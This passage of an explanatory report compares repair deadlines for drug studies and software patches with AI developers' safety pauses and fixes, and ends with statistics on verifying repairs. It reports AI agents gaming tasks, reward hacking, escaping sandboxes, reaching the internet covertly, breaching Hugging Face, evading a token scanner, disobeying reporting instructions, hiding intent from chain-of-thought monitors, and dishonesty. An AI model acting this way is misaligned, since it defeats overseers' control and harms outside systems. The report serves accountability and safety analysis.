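
Studies that are not yet due to start also count as on schedule, which raises the share on schedule at any single date. Following a group of studies over time avoids this problem. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 35% of the 316 studies that the FDA required in its 2018 financial year, and 69% of the 100 that they agreed to in the same year.

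*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed the studies in children that the FDA required for new drugs approved between 2011 and 2023. Of the 222 studies whose original due date had passed by the end of 2024, companies had completed 24% on time and 55% in all. The FDA had extended or replaced 57% of the 222, moving the due date by an average of 2.9 years. Companies had completed 71% of the studies of how a child's body handles a drug, but only 47% of those testing whether the drug works, which the FDA had expected to take about twice as long.

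McGonigle and Bourgeois examined 137 children's studies for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019 and found that 65 had been delayed at some point. The FDA may send a formal letter of non-compliance only after a company misses the final deadline, and it had sent letters about nine of the studies. Companies later finished two of the nine, but the other seven were still late a median of about four years after the letter. The letters did the companies little harm because they could keep selling the drugs to adults in the meantime.

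Less is known about the studies that companies agreed to run. In *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019) checked public records on 27 new clinical trials that companies had agreed to run for drugs approved from 2009 to 2012. The FDA had to publish the progress of these trials. Companies had fulfilled 11 of the commitments and were late with four. The researchers could find no up-to-date status for nine.

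Missing reports may still make the figures look better than they should. Companies must report on their open studies every year, but 13% of the reports due in the 2024 financial year did not arrive that year. When a report is missing, the FDA relies on the latest information it has, so a study can appear to be on schedule after the company has stopped reporting on it.

The FDA also closes some required studies that companies haven't finished. It closed 237 in the 2024 financial year, of which companies had fulfilled 156. It released companies from the other 81, replacing 19 with revised requirements and dropping 62 because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the company had withdrawn the drug. Many of these decisions may have been sensible, but counting every closed study as finished would overstate the number finished by about half.

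### Software on government computers

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to take over a computer. The software's maker usually fixes it by issuing a patch, a small update that every organisation using the software then has to install. Issuing the patch and installing it can each have a deadline.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines for the second step. Since 2021 it has kept a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use and that have a clear remedy. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the catalogue, gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to fix most entries and six months for older ones. Agencies that could not meet a deadline had to take the affected machines off their networks, and CISA granted no waivers.

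On paper this is close to a reactor's completion time, because it sets a time limit and a safe state, and the agency cannot extend its own deadline. But CISA did not penalise agencies that missed the dates, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports. Agencies had to report their progress, and CISA sent a yearly summary to senior officials, including the director of the White House budget office.

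Companies and local governments use much of the same software as federal agencies, but the order does not bind them. Comparing them with the agencies is better than comparing the drug studies, because both groups face the same flaw and the same published date. *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), a study by the security-ratings company Bitsight, used internet scans to track when vulnerable systems disappeared. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 54% in time and other organisations fixed 34%. Across all deadlines, the agencies' lead averaged about 15 percentage points.

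The lead is substantial, but agencies still missed the deadline for nearly half of these urgent flaws. Across all the organisations in the study, the on-time rate was 40%.

The deadline may not explain the whole gap. CISA also scans agencies' systems, sends them weekly reports and gives them a dashboard that marks catalogued flaws, so they may know more about their problems. Bitsight's comparison has no figures from before the 2021 order, so we can't tell from it whether agencies were already faster. An internet scan misses machines deep inside a network, and it may not detect a protection that makes a flaw harmless.

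Bitsight also found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a catalogued flaw and 621 days to fix others. This gap is weaker evidence for the catalogue than it looks, because the catalogued flaws were about twice as likely to be rated critical. Among flaws of medium severity, there was almost no difference in speed. Attackers were also already using the catalogued flaws, which gives organisations a reason to hurry even without a deadline.

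Patching has since slowed. A study by the telecoms company Verizon, reported by CyberScoop, found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon measures this differently from Bitsight, so their medians are not comparable. Deadlines do not give organisations more staff, and the typical organisation had more catalogued flaws to fix than the year before.

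In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new order that updates the 2021 one and lets agencies defer lower-risk flaws so they can fix the worst ones faster. CISA warned that AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

The new deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. The strictest is three days, for a catalogued flaw on a publicly exposed machine, if attackers can exploit the flaw automatically and use it to take full control. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

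For these worst cases, the agency must also check whether someone broke in before it installed the patch, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Under the old order, an agency could have met its deadline and recorded the flaw as fixed while an intruder still had access to its files.

Cloud companies that serve the government face a heavier penalty than the agencies do. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory on the same date. A company that isn't ready can keep its certificate until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that it loses the certificate. A company may still miss a repair date for a valid technical reason, or make a full repair less urgent with an interim measure, such as disconnecting a machine from the internet.

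### Publication as the penalty

No American regulator sets a general deadline for the first step, in which the software's maker writes the patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, sets its own. It reports each flaw privately to the maker and gives it 90 days to release a patch. If the maker does so, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the technical details. If there is no patch after 90 days, the team publishes them anyway.

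Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows 14 extra days if the maker asks for them and will have a patch ready within that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days and the extension is three days.

According to Google Project Zero's FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025), its researchers let software makers choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. They stopped because many fixes took over six months and some never came.

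Results are much better under the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available, makers patched 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch. It has made exceptions for only ten flaws or groups of flaws out of about 2,100. The longest exception was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, which stayed secret for 216 days.

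These figures leave out flaws that the maker declined to fix. Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, counted 14 of these among 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021, while eight others were unfixed and past their deadline. When a maker declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details along with its own view of the maker's response. The team has also found several times that the first patch released was incomplete or created a new flaw.

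Project Zero has no comparison group, and it is judging its own policy. Makers may have become faster for other reasons, such as more frequent attacks. They may also have moved staff from other work, since Project Zero acknowledges that some companies prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Flaws reported without a deadline may then have waited longer, in which case the 97% figure overstates the policy's benefit to users.

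*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by the economists Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, provides independent evidence. It uses records from the early 2000s kept by CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and by SecurityFocus, a security website. It estimates that a maker's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high once the flaw was public. For instance, a maker with a 1% chance of patching each flaw per day would take 69 days to patch half of its flaws, while one with a 2.5% chance would take about 27.

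Makers also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, so it seems to matter who publishes. A weakness of the study is that the published flaws were not chosen at random. If people tend to publish flaws that attackers have already found, makers would have hurried to fix those anyway.

Whoever found the flaw can test whether it is still there and publish the details without legal authority or the maker's permission. In the deferral model, this independent testing brings the chance of detection close to 100%, so even a moderate loss of reputation can outweigh a few weeks of saved work. Publication suits industries where no regulator can order a stop, including most of American AI development. But publication cannot make a product safe, and people keep using the flawed software after the details are public.

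Users may therefore bear some of the penalty. Project Zero argues that the added danger is small, because an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws and the team normally publishes only one. That argument would be less reassuring for an AI model if a single published prompt could get past its safeguards.

Publishing fewer details avoids that problem. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the maker and the product about a week after reporting a flaw, along with the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, is also part of the trial. The public can see that a deadline is running, but attackers learn almost nothing. An outside evaluator could do the same for a defect in an AI model if its contract did not let the developer decide what the evaluator could publish.

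## What AI developers promised to fix, and what they did

Nobody appears to keep a record of AI developers' safety fixes like the ones for drug studies and software patches. The evidence is a handful of cases from 2023 to 2026, and outsiders know about most of them because the companies disclosed them. In some, a developer promised safety work and continued its other work in the meantime. In others, it stopped a training run, a test or a launch until it met a condition.

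### Promises with no stop attached

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. The team was to focus on future systems more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Researchers inside AI companies compete for computing power, so a guaranteed share would have protected the team from the demands of the next product.

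OpenAI's pledge had an end date, July 2027, but no agreed way of counting the 20%. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that staff did not know whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most in the fourth year. Kahn's anonymous sources also said that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never come close to 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

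Some of the researchers continued similar work elsewhere in OpenAI, and in principle the company could still devote the promised computing power to it by 2027. But nobody outside the company could see how it divided its computing power, and no team remained to claim the rest of what was promised.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in its first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, because it named a safe state. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set protections against theft and misuse for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what those protections could handle. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalled this commitment when OpenAI faced a similar choice three years later. Other companies adopted parts of Anthropic's approach. In an older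 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that nine developers' policies included thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model with the protections of the next level up, which staff had to have ready before the launch. But days earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights.

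Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest protections in the second group. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Time reported that the company would still delay development, but only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

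Anthropic said it made the change because its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because governments had done less than it had hoped. It also said that no company could probably reach the highest level of security without government help. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors continued.

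Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a company that paused alone could lose its lead to one with weaker protections. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. The main difference was that a pause was hypothetical then, while by 2026 it could have interrupted the company's main business. Kydland and Prescott's model predicts this kind of reversal when the party that made a promise can still change it. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, but no outside authority did, so the 2023 promise was never binding in the way a reactor licence is.

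Outsiders can examine the risk reports. In August 2026, Anthropic cited a 186-page report to argue that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as the safeguards described there held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. METR reviewed the report and said in November that it understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a review can embarrass a company into correcting its claims, but under the 2023 policy an unfavourable test result was supposed to stop training.

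#### The same training error, more than once

Anthropic's exposure of chains of thought to its reward system is a case closer to ordinary repair, and it happened in at least three ways. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid the practice while training Claude Opus 4. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the chains of thought in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly near the end of training, and the company noticed and disclosed it. A separate error affected about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and had gone unnoticed since Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

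Redwood Research argues that after the first technical error, Anthropic should have reworked its process so that chains of thought could not leak again by another route. Anthropic found one fault but missed how far the problem extended, which is known in a nuclear plant's corrective action programme as the extent of condition.

The larger error would have been easy to find. If 8% of episodes are faulty, checking 100 random episodes would miss the problem only about 1 time in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). The same check would have caught the smaller error at most 1% of the time. Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours once it had occurred in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Building a fairly reliable process to catch such errors before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

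These are an outsider's guesses, and Redwood Research calls them wild speculation. The check also works only if the person doing it knows that chains of thought should stay hidden from the reward system. Still, a frontier developer can easily spare a couple of weeks of one person's time. Redwood Research guesses that the cause was that nobody was responsible for the problem, in which case schedule pressure may have mattered less.

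No outside deadline applied, and only Anthropic could have checked for the errors. The company did publish them, and Redwood Research gives it credit for that. Anthropic's safety case for these models also didn't rely much on reading their chains of thought, so the errors may not reflect how carefully it does the work it considers essential.

OpenAI later reported a similar error, which it had been under no obligation to look for. It discovered the error by building a system that automatically detects this kind of exposure. According to Redwood Research, the company ran the system on past training and found several affected models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty scoring applied to 1.5% of episodes. The detector is a better repair than correcting each error by hand because it can also catch future errors.

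### Stops with restart conditions

In the second half of 2026, developers began stopping work more often. Several stops were substantial, but the developers chose all the restart conditions themselves.

| What stopped | Condition for restarting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, July | Rebuild a misused internal tool and close known weaknesses | Up to 4 days |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August | Secure the research environment and extend monitoring | 2 weeks |
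| OpenAI's largest planned training run, August | Gather more evidence that its models behave as intended | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models, September | Confirm that a network gap is closed and test security further | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None, because OpenAI cancelled it | Permanent |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run, November | Improve security and alignment | At least 6 weeks |

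#### The July restart

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves. Many were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared internal tool and to reach the internet through it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

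On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the tool out of service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. It closed one known weakness, removed exposed passwords and similar credentials, and rebuilt the tool by 8 July. It then resumed its cybersecurity tests, and the same day agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

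OpenAI had repaired the tool, but part of the defect was in the models. The company's later analysis found that agents had cheated on their tasks more and more during one training run, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. The tests gave agents further reason to cheat. One test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Rebuilding the tool deleted the old messages but left both causes of the cheating in place.

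In late May, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant. Nuclear plants use condition reports largely to keep leaders from missing warnings that staff have already seen.

OpenAI had also run these tests without its usual protections, because it wanted to measure what the models were capable of. It later repeated the test with the standard instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. Measuring capability is a reasonable aim, but omitting the protections made the strength of the isolation much more important, and OpenAI restarted after repairing only the weaknesses it knew about.

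Another stop that summer went better, at least by the company's own account. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed for very long tasks failed while staff were using it, in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, then turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The restart conditions were based on the failures. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

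On 24 July, OpenAI also promised to publish a technical report on the investigation but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out on 26 August, together with an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Anyone could see whether OpenAI had published the report, and executives at other AI companies were publicly demanding it, so not publishing it would have harmed the company more than usual.

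#### The August pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" ability in a dangerous field while it is still in development, even if the company has no plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level in cyberattacks. The framework had committed the company to pausing development at this point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and OpenAI did pause part of it. This is good evidence that a self-imposed condition can influence a company once it is met. But OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in had become public less than three weeks earlier, which would have made the rule awkward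 to ignore.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During the pause, it strengthened its research environment and extended its monitoring. Its public account does not mention any outside body assigned to approve the restart.

 eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this was narrower than the word "pause" implies, since other research went on. But OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related projects stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

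Before the largest run, OpenAI wanted to train and test at a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not specify what results would be good enough or set a date. At the same time, it was rewriting the framework that had triggered the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. An update was reasonable, but it meant OpenAI was revising a rule while that rule was holding up its work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

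#### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI also described a rule somewhat like a reactor's completion time. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue, as it does at a reactor.

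The deadline runs from when the alert is sent, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour, a long time for software, even if everyone followed the rule. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This requirement is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, which reserved computing power for research, but it is probably harder to neglect. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools, so a team that wants to train such a model has to provide computing power for the monitoring too.

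#### The September pause

The new controls soon failed in part. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, according to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September.) A human reviewer acknowledged an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, which seems likely, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

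Even so, the response was much faster than in July, when agents had internet access for 11 days before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate.

OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In its statement to the press, the company set a looser condition, requiring only confidence in "additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

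The second condition turned out to matter more than the first. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. After July, the company had cut most of its models' routes to the internet but kept a few for purposes such as record-keeping. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after Hugging Face had not been enough. If OpenAI had closed only the original gap, as it did in July, it would have resumed training with the other flaws still open.

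OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from 20 September, when the affected run stopped. Condon dates the decision to pause the other models to 25 September or shortly after, so most of the work may have stopped for only about six days.

OpenAI said its testing had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. As an interim measure, the company now trains its frontier models with no internet access at all. OpenAI will decide when to lift this strict precaution.

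#### A cancelled release

On 28 September, with its training still paused, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model was dishonest and took unauthorised actions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own, but it did worse on two safety evaluations.

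In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that keeps strictly to its instructions may give up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models, an improvement customers would notice, but OpenAI cancelled the launch the day before its annual developer conference. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons. The decision suggests that launch dates do not always take priority over safety.

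Outsiders could not check the decision, because the reports do not name the two evaluations the model did badly on or give the score it needed. OpenAI said it hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model while it looked for the cause of the problems. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, so customers did not wait long for a newer model.

#### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before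 using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas most of OpenAI's stops followed a specific failure. The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly on the grounds that stopping alone would help nobody. Anthropic evidently could delay its work without a binding rule, but no such rule requires it to keep to the delay.

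January is the earliest that pre-training will start, but it isn't a deadline for finishing the security work. If that work takes longer, Anthropic will have to choose between waiting again and starting before it is done. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A short delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to repair something, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did.

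### Who decided when to restart

These stops were expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and moved staff from other work to security and alignment. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares on the stock market, so they had a strong reason to keep releasing new models. Cancelling a product before its own conference suggests that a company cared about more than appearances, which it could have kept up at less expense.

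OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to stop and what would count as a repair. OpenAI's general promise also leaves the judgment to the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would slow or stop whenever it found that continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". If the company comes to accept more risk, as NASA did with the damaged O-rings, the promise will offer less protection even if OpenAI keeps it.

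METR and Redwood Research came closest to providing an outside check. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI with access to its code, documents and some of its technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs.

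OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. The evaluators described the exercise as a pilot and expected more openness in future. It gave outsiders an unusually close look at a frontier developer's safeguards and revealed faults that the company had missed. Nothing in the published arrangement allowed the evaluators to delay a restart.

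OpenAI has become more open about its defects in other ways. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, along with six reports from the previous six months. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These disclosures make it harder to deny a defect later. Holding OpenAI to a repair schedule would also require a due date for each defect, and its public promises rarely include dates.

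The stops appear to have worked better than the promises, but the comparison is weak. OpenAI dissolved the team it had promised computing power, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and Anthropic's training error recurred in a different form. Most of the stops led to at least some repairs before work resumed. However, companies tend to stop for defects that are urgent or already public, and they would probably have repaired many of those quickly anyway. The comparison also omits promises that companies quietly kept and defects they never disclosed.

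Once work has stopped, people are tempted to declare a repair finished too soon, which is why the NRC kept control of Fort Calhoun's restart checklist. OpenAI judged its own repairs in July, and its agents were back on the internet the same day. It tested far more thoroughly before the October restart, but again decided for itself whether to restart.

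## How to tell whether a defect in an AI model has been fixed

Closure, the recorded decision that a repair is complete, is harder to justify for an AI model than for a mechanical part. A mechanic who replaces a stuck valve can open the new one, measure the flow and compare it with the design, and a valve that works today will very probably work tomorrow.

It is hard to tell whether a defect in an AI model has been fixed, partly because the model's behaviour is statistical. A model may handle the same request safely 999 times and fail on the next attempt, so one successful test is very little evidence of a fix.

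Further training can also bring back a fault. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. It also changed the training tasks, because the model could otherwise have relearned the habit.

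A repair may remove only the symptom that the developer measures. The same model had a reward meant to encourage honesty, which it earned by piling on disclaimers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which OpenAI penalised a model for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model hid its intent, so the repair would have looked more successful than it was to anyone who checked only the chain of thought.

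Models' behaviour also depends on what they believe about a test. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that at least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with that record. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a scorer. Redwood Research warns that training a model on traps designed to tempt it may teach it to recognise traps. Conversely, Anthropic's preliminary view of its own incidents is that models that had been told they were in a simulation may have explained away signs that they had reached the real internet.

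### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a repaired model still fails with probability p each time it runs. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, testers usually ask which rate would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the model could still plausibly fail 1% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

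The same arithmetic applies to a fault in the training process, if someone picks training episodes at random and inspects them.

| True fault rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Chance that 100 random checks find it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 300 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1% |

Anthropic's two technical errors with chains of thought, which affected about 8% and under 0.01% of episodes, sit at opposite ends of this table.

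Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about 100 times a day.

A single failure in n trials also raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs roughly 47,000 trials, rather than 30,000, to show the same 1 in 10,000. If the developer instead patches the model and restarts the count after each failure, a defect that hasn't been fixed can eventually pass by luck. Suppose ten successive patches all leave the failure rate at exactly 1 in 10,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-trial test, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A record of closure should therefore list the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

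Before the trials begin, someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating.

### When the trials are not independent

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so that knowing the result of one does not help predict the next. It also assumes that they are a fair sample of the situations in which the model will be used. Tests of AI models often violate both assumptions.

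A tester might reach 30,000 trials by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. If the model always fails in some scenarios and never in others, the repeats add no information. The tester effectively has 300 trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%.

Trials can also affect one another. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in its July tests, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents it examined, all active on the board around the time of the attack on Hugging Face, quickly joined in. Hundreds of failures therefore followed from a few discoveries. Thousands of clean trials with properly isolated agents would provide little evidence of how the same agents behave once they can communicate.

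Training faults also tend to cluster. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's article quotes a statement that one error had affected only computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. A check of 100 episodes from ordinary coding tasks would have missed that error, however large it was elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests that some audits should concentrate on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where the smaller error occurred.

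An attacker deliberately violates the sampling assumption by looking for requests that make a safeguard fail. A safeguard that fails on one request in a million is of little use if an attacker can find that request and send it repeatedly.

### Four kinds of evidence

No single test deals with all these problems, so a developer can combine four checks: replaying the original failure, testing new variants of it, auditing the process that caused it, and monitoring the repaired system in use.

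#### Replaying the original failure

The most direct check is to recreate the situation in which the model failed and run it again. The rarer the failure was, the more repeats the check needs. A fault that appeared once in 1,000 runs would not appear in 100 repeats about 90% of the time, even if nobody had fixed it.

Fixes for frequent failures are much easier to check. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not use them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

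OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If an attack succeeds half the time, five attempts in a row would all fail by chance only 3% of the time, so a tester could confirm within minutes that the repair had made a difference. OpenAI's account does not mention a retest by CAISI, and NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, refers readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements. The speed is still impressive, although OpenAI probably repaired the software around the model, which is quicker to change than the model's behaviour.

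OpenAI's replay in 2026 concerned behaviour. The company had withdrawn a model designed for long tasks after it took unauthorised actions during internal use. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes two of these actions. In one task, the model was told to report some results only on Slack, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into pieces and reassembled it later.

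Each step in such a sequence can look harmless, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new controls caught far more misaligned actions than before and that the ones they missed were low in severity.

This is useful evidence, but OpenAI chose the situations and rated the severity itself, and Tarre does not report how many actions the controls caught. Severity can also depend on luck. In one incident OpenAI described, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, and the command did no harm because it timed out.

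The replay also mainly tested the monitor. If the controls caught misaligned actions, the model was still attempting some of them. That may be good enough if the repair only had to stop dangerous actions from succeeding, so the specification has to state whether the repair must also stop the model from attempting them.

#### Testing fresh variants

A model can pass a rerun of the reported case even if the developer corrected only that case. Testing it on new variants of the case, preferably written by someone who did not work on the fix, shows whether the fix extends further.

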